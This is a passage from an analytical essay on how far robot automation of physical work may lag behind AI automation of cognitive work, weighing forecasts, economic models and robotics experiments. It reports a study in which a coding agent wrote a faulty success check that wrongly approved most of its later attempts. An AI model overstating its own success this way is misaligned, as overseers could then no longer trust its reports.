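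The forecasts have also moved back and forth. In February 2025, the median forecast for the second question was April 2030. By October it was June 2033, according to Metaculus, and nine months later it was back in 2030. Forecasters once expected weakly general AI in January 2026, which has passed. These shifts are about as large as the three-year gap between the forecasts for the two questions.

### The expert panel

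The Forecasting Research Institute runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote in 2030 on which scenario best matched events. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to choose a "rapid" scenario.

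The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism, it changed the report to match the question, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements can be very different. For example, a forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give it no chance of winning a majority. Even correctly worded, the result is a share of votes for a description of AI as a whole, so it gives no separate date for robots.

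### Brooks's predictions and his own scoring

Brooks has published dated predictions about robots since 1 January 2018. Many take the form "no earlier than". In summer 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviewed those that were still open:

| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!") |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 |
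| A robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 |
| A robot that can carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 |

Brooks marked the last two predictions as correct 18 months early. He argued that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the elder-care tasks, so a robot that does several would not be in use by 2028. He expects such a robot to take much longer, and says he was too optimistic in 2018 about how much research governments and companies would fund.

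Brooks's record supports scepticism about short timescales, but it cannot show how long the wait will be. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true whether the robot arrives a year after the date or a century after it. Of these four predictions, only the one about hands has a latest date. Brooks also scores himself, and he sometimes claims accuracy when companies deliver less than they promised. For example, he points out that people still help Waymo's cars remotely.

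Brooks was also unimpressed by demonstrations in the home, which he said took place on tidy film sets. About two months later, Figure's robots succeeded in just over half of their trials in unfamiliar homes. Tidying a living room is easier than handling the steps and narrow gaps he has in mind, but the test weakens his claim that there had been no real progress.

Other roboticists' forecasts have been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Moravec expected household robots far too early, while Holson expected robots to take much longer than they did to complete most of his challenges.

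### Erdil's case for decades

Some forecasters expect cognitive automation to take decades too, so late dates for robots don't necessarily mean a long lag between the two. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for automating all remote work and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

Erdil started from the wages paid for work that people can do from home, roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and took that as the revenue AI would earn if it did all of that work. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if its sales kept growing at the same percentage rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median forecast is much later.

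A second calculation led to a similar date. He assumed that AI would at first need as much computing power as the people it replaced:

1. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years.
2. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second.
3. All human brains together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, if each performs 10¹⁵.

AI would then have about ten times the computing power of humanity. The date could be wrong by many years in either direction, because it depends on annual spending of about 100 times what the world spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024.

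Erdil also applied Moravec's paradox to differences among cognitive tasks. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as computers took on work that the brain does well. AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then does not refute this, because proofs are very different from the messy parts of office work. But it makes his doubts about automating research less persuasive, now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development.

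He gave no date for physical work, but he had argued earlier that plumbers and surgeons would be automated after most cognitive work. This suggests a date later than 2045, though how much later is unclear.

Short-term accuracy has not yet shown which forecasters' dates are more reliable. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

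### The lags these forecasts imply

Subtracting the cognitive date from the physical one gives very different answers. A negative figure means that forecasters expected the physical milestone first.

| Forecast | Cognitive milestone | Physical milestone | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Replacing AI researchers: 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Replacing surgeons: 2047 to 2062 | −34 to −83 years |
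| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Publishable theorems: 2045 | Wiring a house: 2040 | −5 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task: 2047 | Every occupation: 2116 | 69 years, though both cover physical work |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI: September 2027 | General AI, including robotic assembly: November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |
| Brooks, 2018 | A conversational program that remembers context, in general use: 2025 | Dexterous hands generally available: 2030 to 2040 | 5 to 15 years |
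| Erdil, 2025 | All remote work: about 2045 | No date | None |

None of these forecasts compares nearly all cognitive tasks with nearly all physical ones. For instance, people would still do most work after either of Brooks's two milestones was reached. The Metaculus figure of three years is the most recent, but it comes from questions that differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed both roboticists and AI experts. Grace and colleagues report that the roboticists' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2065, and the AI experts' was 2061. The question covered all work, so these similar answers don't show whether roboticists expected physical tasks to take longer to automate.

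Roboticists often have money at stake too. Agility's plan to have 7,000 robots at work by 2030 is a sales target from a company seeking investors. Sceptics can also have commercial interests. Brooks's company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories, where they may compete with humanoids.

Better questions would improve these surveys more than different respondents would. The difference between two median dates can misrepresent the lag that forecasters expect, even when the same people answer both questions. Suppose three people expect cognitive automation in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and physical automation in 2060, 2041 and 2051 respectively. The medians, 2040 and 2051, are 11 years apart, but two of the three people expect a lag of only one year.

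A survey could avoid this by asking each person how many years after nearly all cognitive tasks are automated they expect robots to do nearly all physical ones. To answer, respondents would have to estimate how much AI would speed up robotics. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about faster progress, and the median answer was a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of high-level machine intelligence. But by definition, machines could already do every physical task by then, so the answer doesn't help estimate how soon robots would catch up.

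## Economic models that separate the two kinds of work

Economists assume that robots will lag behind cognitive AI and calculate how the lag would affect output and pay. Their models do not predict how long the lag will last. The main idea is that manual work becomes a bottleneck. For example, a hospital with free, unlimited diagnoses but no extra nurses can treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after, so nursing becomes more valuable.

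### A small economy in which cognitive work is nearly free

The more easily cognitive work can replace physical work, the less physical work limits output. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the use of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, whatever becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. Epoch AI gives the example of farming, which made up most of many pre-industrial economies but is now 1% to 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity is above 1, the share grows, as it did for British textiles after machines made them cheaper.

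A standard formula for output Y, when the two kinds of work start out equally important, is:

Y = [½C^ρ + ½P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is the amount of cognitive work, P is the amount of physical work and σ is the elasticity. If C and P both start at 1, output is 1 and each kind of work earns half of all income. Suppose AI then increases cognitive work a hundredfold while physical work stays the same.

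| | Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) | Easy substitution (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Highest possible output with unlimited cognitive work | 2 | No limit |
| Physical work's share of income | 99% | 9% |
| Pay for an hour of physical work, compared with before | 3.9 times | 5.5 times |

With poor substitution, output is 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. With easy substitution, it is (0.5 × √100 + 0.5)² = 30.25. Physical workers do well in both cases. Easy substitution cuts their share of income to 9%, but the economy grows to 30 times its original size, so an hour of their work pays more than it does with poor substitution.

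Output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, but it may be very high. In this example, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.6 and 512 at 0.9. At 0.9, the economy could grow enormously before a shortage of physical work stopped it.

### The gains from automating remote work alone

In 2025, Epoch AI used a formula of this kind to estimate how much the US economy would grow if AI automated all remote work and robots did not improve. It used GPT-4o to label the tasks in O\*NET and found that people could do 34% of them from home with a computer. It then assumed that AI would increase the amount of remote work 100 to 1,000 times and that half of the displaced workers would move to other jobs. The economy would double at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. If this growth took a decade, the annual rate would be more than 7% in the first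 case and more than 25% in the second.

The lower estimate depends heavily on people changing jobs. If nobody changed jobs, non-remote work would stay at 66% of the original total, and output could rise to at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. If half of the remote workers moved to non-remote jobs, non-remote work would grow by about a quarter and the maximum would rise to 1.9 times. More than two fifths of the gain would therefore come from former remote workers doing jobs that AI could not do.

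Epoch AI considers the higher estimate more likely, partly because of evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work altogether. Fitting the formula to employment and output data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against relying on the exact number.

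The pandemic shift to remote work is weak evidence about replacing physical work. Lawyers working from home were still doing legal work, and the pandemic did not show that more legal work could make up for fewer plumbers. Government stimulus also supported spending, and output statistics may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. Epoch AI acknowledges that the shift may have gone smoothly because many jobs never needed an office, but argues that, if so, AI could automate more work than the 34% figure suggests, so the gains would still be large.

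Its other evidence is the elasticity of substitution between workers with more and less education. Most published estimates are between 1 and 3, and the true value may be nearer 4 because journals tend to publish lower estimates. But education is a poor guide to which work is physical, since surgeons have degrees and many call-centre workers do not. The studies also covered much smaller changes than a hundredfold increase in one kind of work.

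Other economists chose much lower elasticities. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use 0.6, which they take from research on machines and labour in American factories. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other economists assume even lower values. In a separate essay, Epoch AI argues that people overrate the effect of such bottlenecks on growth, though it advises only moderate confidence in very fast growth. Nobody in this dispute has directly measured the elasticity between cognitive and physical work, which determines whether automating remote work would double the economy or multiply it many times.

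### The Moravec gap in Restrepo's growth model

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, or compute. In its model, each kind of work requires a certain amount of compute to replace a unit of human work. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, because the economy cannot keep growing unless more of it is done or its value rises without limit. Growth does not depend on other work, such as crafts or literature.

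As compute grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People can still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Output keeps growing with compute while wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption by giving physical work a much higher compute price than cognitive work. The difference is the "Moravec gap". Machines can replace all the labour available for a kind of work once

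Q > α × L

where Q is the economy's yearly compute, α is the compute price of an hour of work and L is the number of hours people can work in a year. The sample run starts with 10²² FLOP a year, growing by about 22% annually, and a billion hours of labour.

| | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute price of one hour | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Compute needed to replace a billion hours | 10²³ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
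| Years until the economy has that much | 11.5 | 92.1 |

In Bara's model, labour receives all income at the start, about half once machines do all the cognitive work, and nothing by year 100. The figure of one half follows from setting the elasticity at exactly 1, which fixes each kind of work's share of income at whatever value the modeller chooses. At an elasticity of 0.5, labour's share would instead climb back towards 100% as cognitive work became more plentiful, while at 2 it would keep falling.

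The two dates also mark different stages of automation. The last people leave cognitive work after 11.5 years, while 92.1 years is when it first becomes worthwhile to use any compute for physical work. Until then, the same compute produces more by doing cognitive work. By year 100, people would still do about a third of the physical work and, under Restrepo's formula, receive about 17% of income. Machines would do 95% of physical work only after about 110 years, roughly a century after they reached that share of cognitive work.

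### How the lag depends on the assumptions

The time between Bara's two dates follows from a short calculation:

1. After t years, compute has grown from Q₀ to Q₀ × e^(gt), where g is its growth rate (0.2 in the sample run).
2. It reaches α₁ × L, enough to replace cognitive labour, in year t₁. It reaches α₂ × L, enough to replace physical labour, in year t₂.
3. Dividing the second amount by the first gives e^(g(t₂ − t₁)) = α₂ / α₁.
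4. The lag is therefore t₂ − t₁ = ln(α₂ / α₁) / g.

In the sample run, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, so the lag is 16.1 / 0.2, or about 81 years. The starting compute and the amount of labour cancel out.

The starting figure is inconsistent. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² FLOP per second, but the sample run uses 10²² FLOP per year, about 30 million times less. With the per-second figure, the model implies that physical work will become automatable in about six years and that machines finished automating cognitive work about 75 years ago. These dates are meaningless, but the gap between them is still 81 years.

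The price ratio and the growth rate matter a lot. Bara cites ranges of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP per second for reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for manipulation or navigation. Physical work could therefore cost 100 to ten million times as much as reasoning, and the sample run uses the top of that range. Bara cites Erdil's essay on Moravec's paradox for the physical figures, but that essay estimates only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole human brain.

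Erdil's 20-year projection starts from 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, the estimated capacity of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024, and implies growth of 66% a year. Kording and Marinescu simulate AI capital that doubles every two years or every six months. The table gives the lag in years for each combination.

| Growth in compute | Physical work costs 100 times as much | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
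|---|---|---|---|
| 22% a year (Bara) | 23 | 46 | 81 |
| Doubling every two years | 13 | 27 | 47 |
| 66% a year (from Erdil's figures) | 9 | 18 | 32 |
| Doubling every six months | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The model is therefore compatible with a lag of three years or of 81. It also assumes that the compute each kind of work requires stays constant, although better algorithms reduce it. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, or about threefold each year. If the compute required for both kinds of work fell that fast, the 81-year lag would shrink to about 12 years. If only cognitive work benefited, the ratio of manual to cognitive compute requirements would grow, and the lag would lengthen.

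### Whether compute is the right constraint for robots

Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and where necessary treats compute as a bundle of computing power and energy. But a robot also needs a body, and bodies get cheaper more slowly than computation. According to Kording and Marinescu, the inflation-adjusted price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year. They estimate that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months.

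If robot bodies are the constraint, we can infer little from the growth of compute about how far the automation of manual work will lag behind that of knowledge work. At the pace of the past 30 years, robots would need about another 30 years to close the fivefold cost gap with human welders, even if computation were free. Thompson and colleagues add that scarce materials, space and energy could limit growth in a highly automated economy.

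Compute doesn't seem to be the main constraint on robot software either, because many developers have spare chips but lack recordings of physical work. In Restrepo's terms, a task has an infinite compute price until someone discovers how a machine can do it. The lag would then depend on when those discoveries happen, which can't be calculated from a price ratio or a growth rate.

In Restrepo's model, wages adjust smoothly as compute grows if automation is limited by scarce compute, but they can change abruptly after a breakthrough if it is limited by missing knowledge. In the second case, plumbers' pay might rise for years because office work had become cheap, then fall soon after robots could do plumbing.

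High costs could still delay adoption after a breakthrough. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. The study estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But computer vision is cognitive, so high costs could delay both kinds of automation without necessarily lengthening the lag between them.

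### Wages while robots lag behind

The small economy above left out what happens to people who lose cognitive jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, many of them move to physical work, where the stock of tools and machinery stays fixed. Wages rise at first because AI makes the whole economy more productive, but later fall as more workers share the same equipment. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise while cognitive work is being automated and then level off. Investing in physical equipment would also support wages by giving each new worker more to work with.

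Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, modelled the US economy up to 2030. They divided occupations into cognitive ones, which account for 62.4% of employment, and all others, and assumed that AI would affect only the cognitive group. Their three scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

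| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

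In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work. An electrician earns a third more than they would without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

This result differs from that of the small economy, where poor substitution gave physical workers 99% of income, because cognitive work does not become as cheap. In the extreme scenario, AI makes each task it affects about 2.2 times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, an automated task still takes roughly two thirds of its former share of spending, and that money now goes to capital instead of workers. If the task became 100 times cheaper, it would take only a tenth of its former share. A shortage of physical workers therefore protects labour's share only after cognitive work has become very cheap.

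The results also depend on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario could fall freely, they would be 42% lower than without AI, while other wages would be 70% higher. If cognitive wages adjusted very slowly, they would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

The models classify work differently. Kording and Marinescu treat surgery as physical work, while Korinek and colleagues treat it as a cognitive occupation. Kording and Marinescu estimate that about 30% of workers do physical work, whereas Epoch AI counts 66% of tasks as not remote. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between cognitive and physical work, unlimited cognitive work could raise output to 3.3 times its initial level if physical work started with 30% of income, but to 1.5 times if it started with 66%.

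Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It is therefore unclear how long physical workers would keep their higher pay, which matters to anyone thinking of changing trades. Suppose an office worker gives up two years' pay to train as an electrician, and wages stay at the levels in the extreme scenario. If both jobs paid the same before AI, the worker would need about four years as an electrician to recover the lost pay. Retraining would pay off if robots were 20 years behind, but not if they could wire a house three years after the course ended.

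## Scenarios in which robots catch up quickly

Robotics research, engineering and factory management are largely cognitive work, so AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks could do most of this work. Some forecasters therefore expect robots to take over physical work within a few years of such AI being developed, even if robots are improving slowly at the time.

The lag is the time it takes to develop robots that can do nearly all physical tasks, plus the time it takes to build enough of them. AI might shorten development by running the research, by controlling robots itself, or by getting more training data out of simulations and existing video. It might speed up production by converting factories and using robots to build robots. Meanwhile, it could direct human workers, which would raise output but not shorten the lag, because people would still be doing the physical tasks.

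### AI systems that do robotics research

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, already do some of this research. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave them real two-armed robots to improve. People first helped the agents write routines that reset the scene after each trial and checked whether the robot had succeeded. The agents then worked alone, reading the research literature, changing the training code, trying the new policy and studying its failures. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, with up to eight retries allowed per trial.

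Agents can also program robots much faster than people can. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team, though the researchers said robotics was far from solved.

Physical trials limit how much AI can speed up robotics research. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, half of them for thinking and programming and half for running robots. If AI did the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take more than 50 weeks.

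Running more robots at once speeds up learning, but less than proportionally. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, the time needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into position fell from about five hours to two. If part of that time shrinks in proportion to the number of robots and the rest is fixed, about 1.6 hours would remain however many robots were added. Faster AI could shorten this remainder, because some of it was not physical work. With eight robots, the AI agents spent more time reading each other's results and less time running experiments.

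The same is true of longer projects. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write their own control programs for two robot arms. The time to first success ranged from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped block. After ten days, the agents still had no program that could plug in an Ethernet cable by itself. But much of the time went on coordination between agents. When a second agent had to approve each program, the typical wait between trials was 17 minutes, compared with about three minutes without approval.

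An agent that judges its own work can also overestimate its success. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a faulty test for success while practising in simulation. The test approved 699 later attempts, and 91% of those approvals were wrong. On real robots, six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had set up, and two succeeded in only four scenes. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions.

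These failures partly support the case for a short lag, because many were failures of judgement. In three quarters of the 116 failed or partly failed tests on real robots, a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen stopped the robot. For example, one agent decided that the arm could reach only 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 56. Better reasoning should prevent mistakes like this without any change to the robot.

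Research on robot bodies will be harder to speed up. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), coding agents designed every robot, but human researchers built and tested all the physical ones. Testing durability is especially slow. If a joint has to last 10,000 hours, running it for that long takes almost 14 months. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the joint, but they then have to judge whether it would wear out the same way under normal use.

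### Frontier models that control robots

In an August 2026 essay, Amelia Michael argued that progress in frontier models had so far done little for robotics. Robot foundation models often contain small vision-language models, with perhaps three or seven billion parameters. These can already recognise a cup and understand an instruction, so better ones do not necessarily improve the robot's movements.

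But Michael thought this could change suddenly. A frontier model that was capable and fast enough might control a robot directly, though she thought it would more probably start by making the high-level decisions and leave the movements to smaller control models. Robots could then improve without the huge datasets that developers are now collecting, and forecasts based on robot scaling laws would underestimate how fast they improve.

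She also conceded that coding agents had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, although they were very useful in related fields. This might mean there is no substitute for collecting more real-world data.

Her concession soon looked out of date. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with much better spatial reasoning than earlier ones. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, and Astra used it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture (Kai Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports another test, in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

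The *SEAR* experiments compared two ways of using such models. The model either wrote a program in advance, which then ran without it, or chose each command while the robot worked. The five tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, pushing the T-shaped block, standing a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling a word with letters.

| Model | Score with a program written in advance | Score when controlling the robot live |
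|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 66% |

Astra benefited from live control because it looked at a new image about once per movement and could correct its mistakes. Fable mostly wrote scripts even when it could have acted step by step. Each model practised each task only once, and the live tests used five scenes per task, so small differences in the table mean little, but Astra's improvement is too large to dismiss easily.

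If frontier models control robots, general progress in AI also improves robotics. In the simulated part of *SEAR*, models that scored higher on a general index of ability usually controlled robots better, and the differences were larger on harder tasks. The agents seldom used the route Michael considered more probable. They had access to a pretrained robot foundation model, but when they started without saved skills, only 2% of their programs for the hardest tasks called it.

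Coding agents have also overtaken trained robot policies in simulation. On the RoboDojo benchmark, where trained policies had managed at most 15% in any category, programs written by the agents in *PyRUA-REAL* succeeded in 74% of precise tasks, 56% of long ones and 41% of tasks with changed scenes. (The paper also gives an overall average of about 84%, which cannot be right if the separate figures are. With those three scores, the average of the benchmark's five categories could be at most 74%.)

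Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows the same change across several benchmarks. By November 2026, general language models ranked first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. In three months, the leader's odds of beating π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, had risen from 11 to 1 to 104 to 1. The increase is less dramatic as a win rate, which rose from 92% to 99%. But the share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months, after rising from 17% to 25% in the previous year.

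Speed is still a problem. Astra's attempt to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, with 50 commands a second, lasted only five seconds. Live control works for slower tasks but takes a long time. The median live attempt in *SEAR* took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for a program written in advance. In *PyRUA-REAL*, an agent that wrote its code during the task took 13.7 minutes to stack five blocks, including 10.6 minutes spent waiting for the model. A model ten times as fast would cut the total to about four minutes, so this delay may shrink quickly.

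Delicate contact may be a more lasting obstacle. The scripted program for the Ethernet cable failed in all four attempts. With Astra checking progress and making decisions between movements, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts. The model can make these decisions slowly, but the movement itself still depends on fast control and on sensing contact. These experiments show that frontier models have begun to speed up robotics. They are much weaker evidence about plumbing, because the robots worked on tabletops with objects that were easy to see.

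### Simulations and existing video

Robots could learn much faster if they did not need new recordings from the real world. Michael suggests that a frontier model might build a far more realistic simulation by working out properties such as friction. It might also infer the movements and forces missing from existing videos of people at work. A robotics company could then train a capable robot soon after a new frontier model came out.

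Both methods have early examples. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings of a robot demonstration from several cameras and data on the robot's movements. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene in a simulator and estimated its physical properties. In another experiment, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon filmed a person doing a new task, and Astra copied it with a robot arm on the first try.

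Agents may not need to get a simulation right on the first try if they can correct it against reality. The agents in *RoboBuilder* proposed changes to their simulator after seeing videos of real robots, and the system accepted a change only after an automatic check. *SimEX* (2026), from a team at Amazon, also uses coding agents for simulation-based robotics research.

Simulation still misleads agents about how well a policy works. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues tested learned to push a T-shaped block in simulation, but two failed with a real robot. *SEAR* reports that it was hard to build an accurate simulation of a 22-joint robot hand. The agent practised on the real hand instead, and within two and a half hours it could type more than five digits a second on a number pad.

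Video doesn't record forces, and even a very capable model can only estimate them. Developers can partly avoid this problem by training a policy on the whole range of plausible forces, so that it can open both a loose jar lid and a tight one. This works best if the robot can sense the difference and adjust.

The clearest success with video that Michael found was Figure's navigation system, which learned from recordings of people without any robot demonstrations. But Figure seems to have made those recordings for this purpose, and it trained the robot's basic movements by other methods. The claim that existing video can teach robots manipulation on a large scale therefore remains speculative.

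### People who follow instructions from AI

AI could guide people through manual work before robots are ready to do it. A worker would wear a camera and an earpiece, or augmented-reality glasses, and AI would explain each step. Someone who had never repaired a boiler could replace a valve while AI identified the part, checked the regulations and noticed mistakes.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, treats AI-directed human labour as the first phase of a rapid expansion of industry and suggests that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The same idea appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In its darker ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations in 2028. Displaced office workers move there for high pay, and a superintelligent AI directs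 them through phones and glasses as they build factories.

Extra workers alone could not produce a tenfold increase. By Epoch AI's count, about a third of US tasks can be done remotely. If everyone who does those tasks moved to physical work, physical labour would rise by only about half. Better tools, designs and management would still have to make each worker nearly seven times as productive.

AI can supply a worker with knowledge more easily than with manual skill. A novice electrician could follow a wiring diagram through an earpiece on the first day, but even perfect instructions wouldn't keep a novice welder from making bad welds. Some expertise is also unwritten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI, Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, it might take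 decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on such knowledge first, and that more capable AI would learn faster by trial and error.

AI-directed labour would have mixed effects on the lag. Cheap human workers would make the need for robots less urgent, particularly if former office workers could enter the trades without years of training. Their entry would also reduce the high pay that economic models predict for electricians while robots lag behind. But the workers' cameras would record large amounts of skilled manual work, giving robot developers the data they need.

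### From 100,000 robots to a billion

At recent rates of production, the world will have roughly 100,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2026. Reaching a billion, or about one for every eight people, means multiplying that number by 10,000. This takes about 13.3 doublings, because 2¹³·³ is approximately 10,000. The time it takes depends entirely on how long each doubling lasts:

| Time to double | Where the figure comes from | Years to reach a billion |
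|---|---|---|
| 1 week | The fastest growth that Forethought's researchers discuss | 0.3 |
| 6 months | Humanoid production, 2022 to 2025 | 6.6 |
| 1 year | *The Industrial Explosion*; *AI 2027*; Binder | 13 |
| 20 months | Binder, if the economy reinvests half its output | 22 |
| 3 years | Average for all types of robot | 40 |
| 8 years | Industrial robot arms, 2022 to 2025 | 109 |

The growth rates for existing robots come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which warns against extrapolating the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025.

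*The Industrial Explosion* describes a scenario in which AI directs human workers until robots eventually replace them. The factories and robots at first reproduce themselves about once a year. Much later, very small machines that assemble products atom by atom could multiply within days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits natural resources would impose. Nobody knows how to build such machines, so they are a poor basis for estimating when robots will do manual work such as plumbing.

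A yearly doubling is easier to justify. According to *AI 2027*, a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure in a more systematic way:

1. He took US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that a smelter needs to make aluminium.
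2. He combined them with tables of the buildings and machinery that each industry uses.
3. He assumed that robots and computers replaced all human labour, and treated them as more equipment for the economy to make.
4. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested its output.

The answer was about a year, or well under two years including construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

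Binder expects a slower start because the economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make more. In his simulations, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production grows from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

The calculation assumes that AI can already operate robots well enough to do all the work in mines and factories and on building sites. It therefore shows how fast capable robots could multiply, not how soon anyone will develop them. Binder defends the assumption by arguing that an AI system able to do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate machinery. He also points out that people have done skilled work with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-part hooks that have no sense of touch. These examples are good evidence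 against the claim that robots need human-like hands, but weaker evidence that robots would work quickly or cheaply, since remote manipulators were worth using only where people could not go.

In *AI 2027*, converting existing factories gives the robot build-up a head start. By the end of 2028, the special economic zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even without outside trade. Starting with ten million robots reduces the number of doublings needed to reach a billion from 13 to fewer than seven.

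In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one of the scenario's authors had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If the robot build-up slowed in proportion, production would reach a million robots a month between spring 2029 and summer 2030. But progress so far tests only the software part of the scenario, since its robot boom does not begin until 2028.

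### Factory conversion, gearboxes and permits

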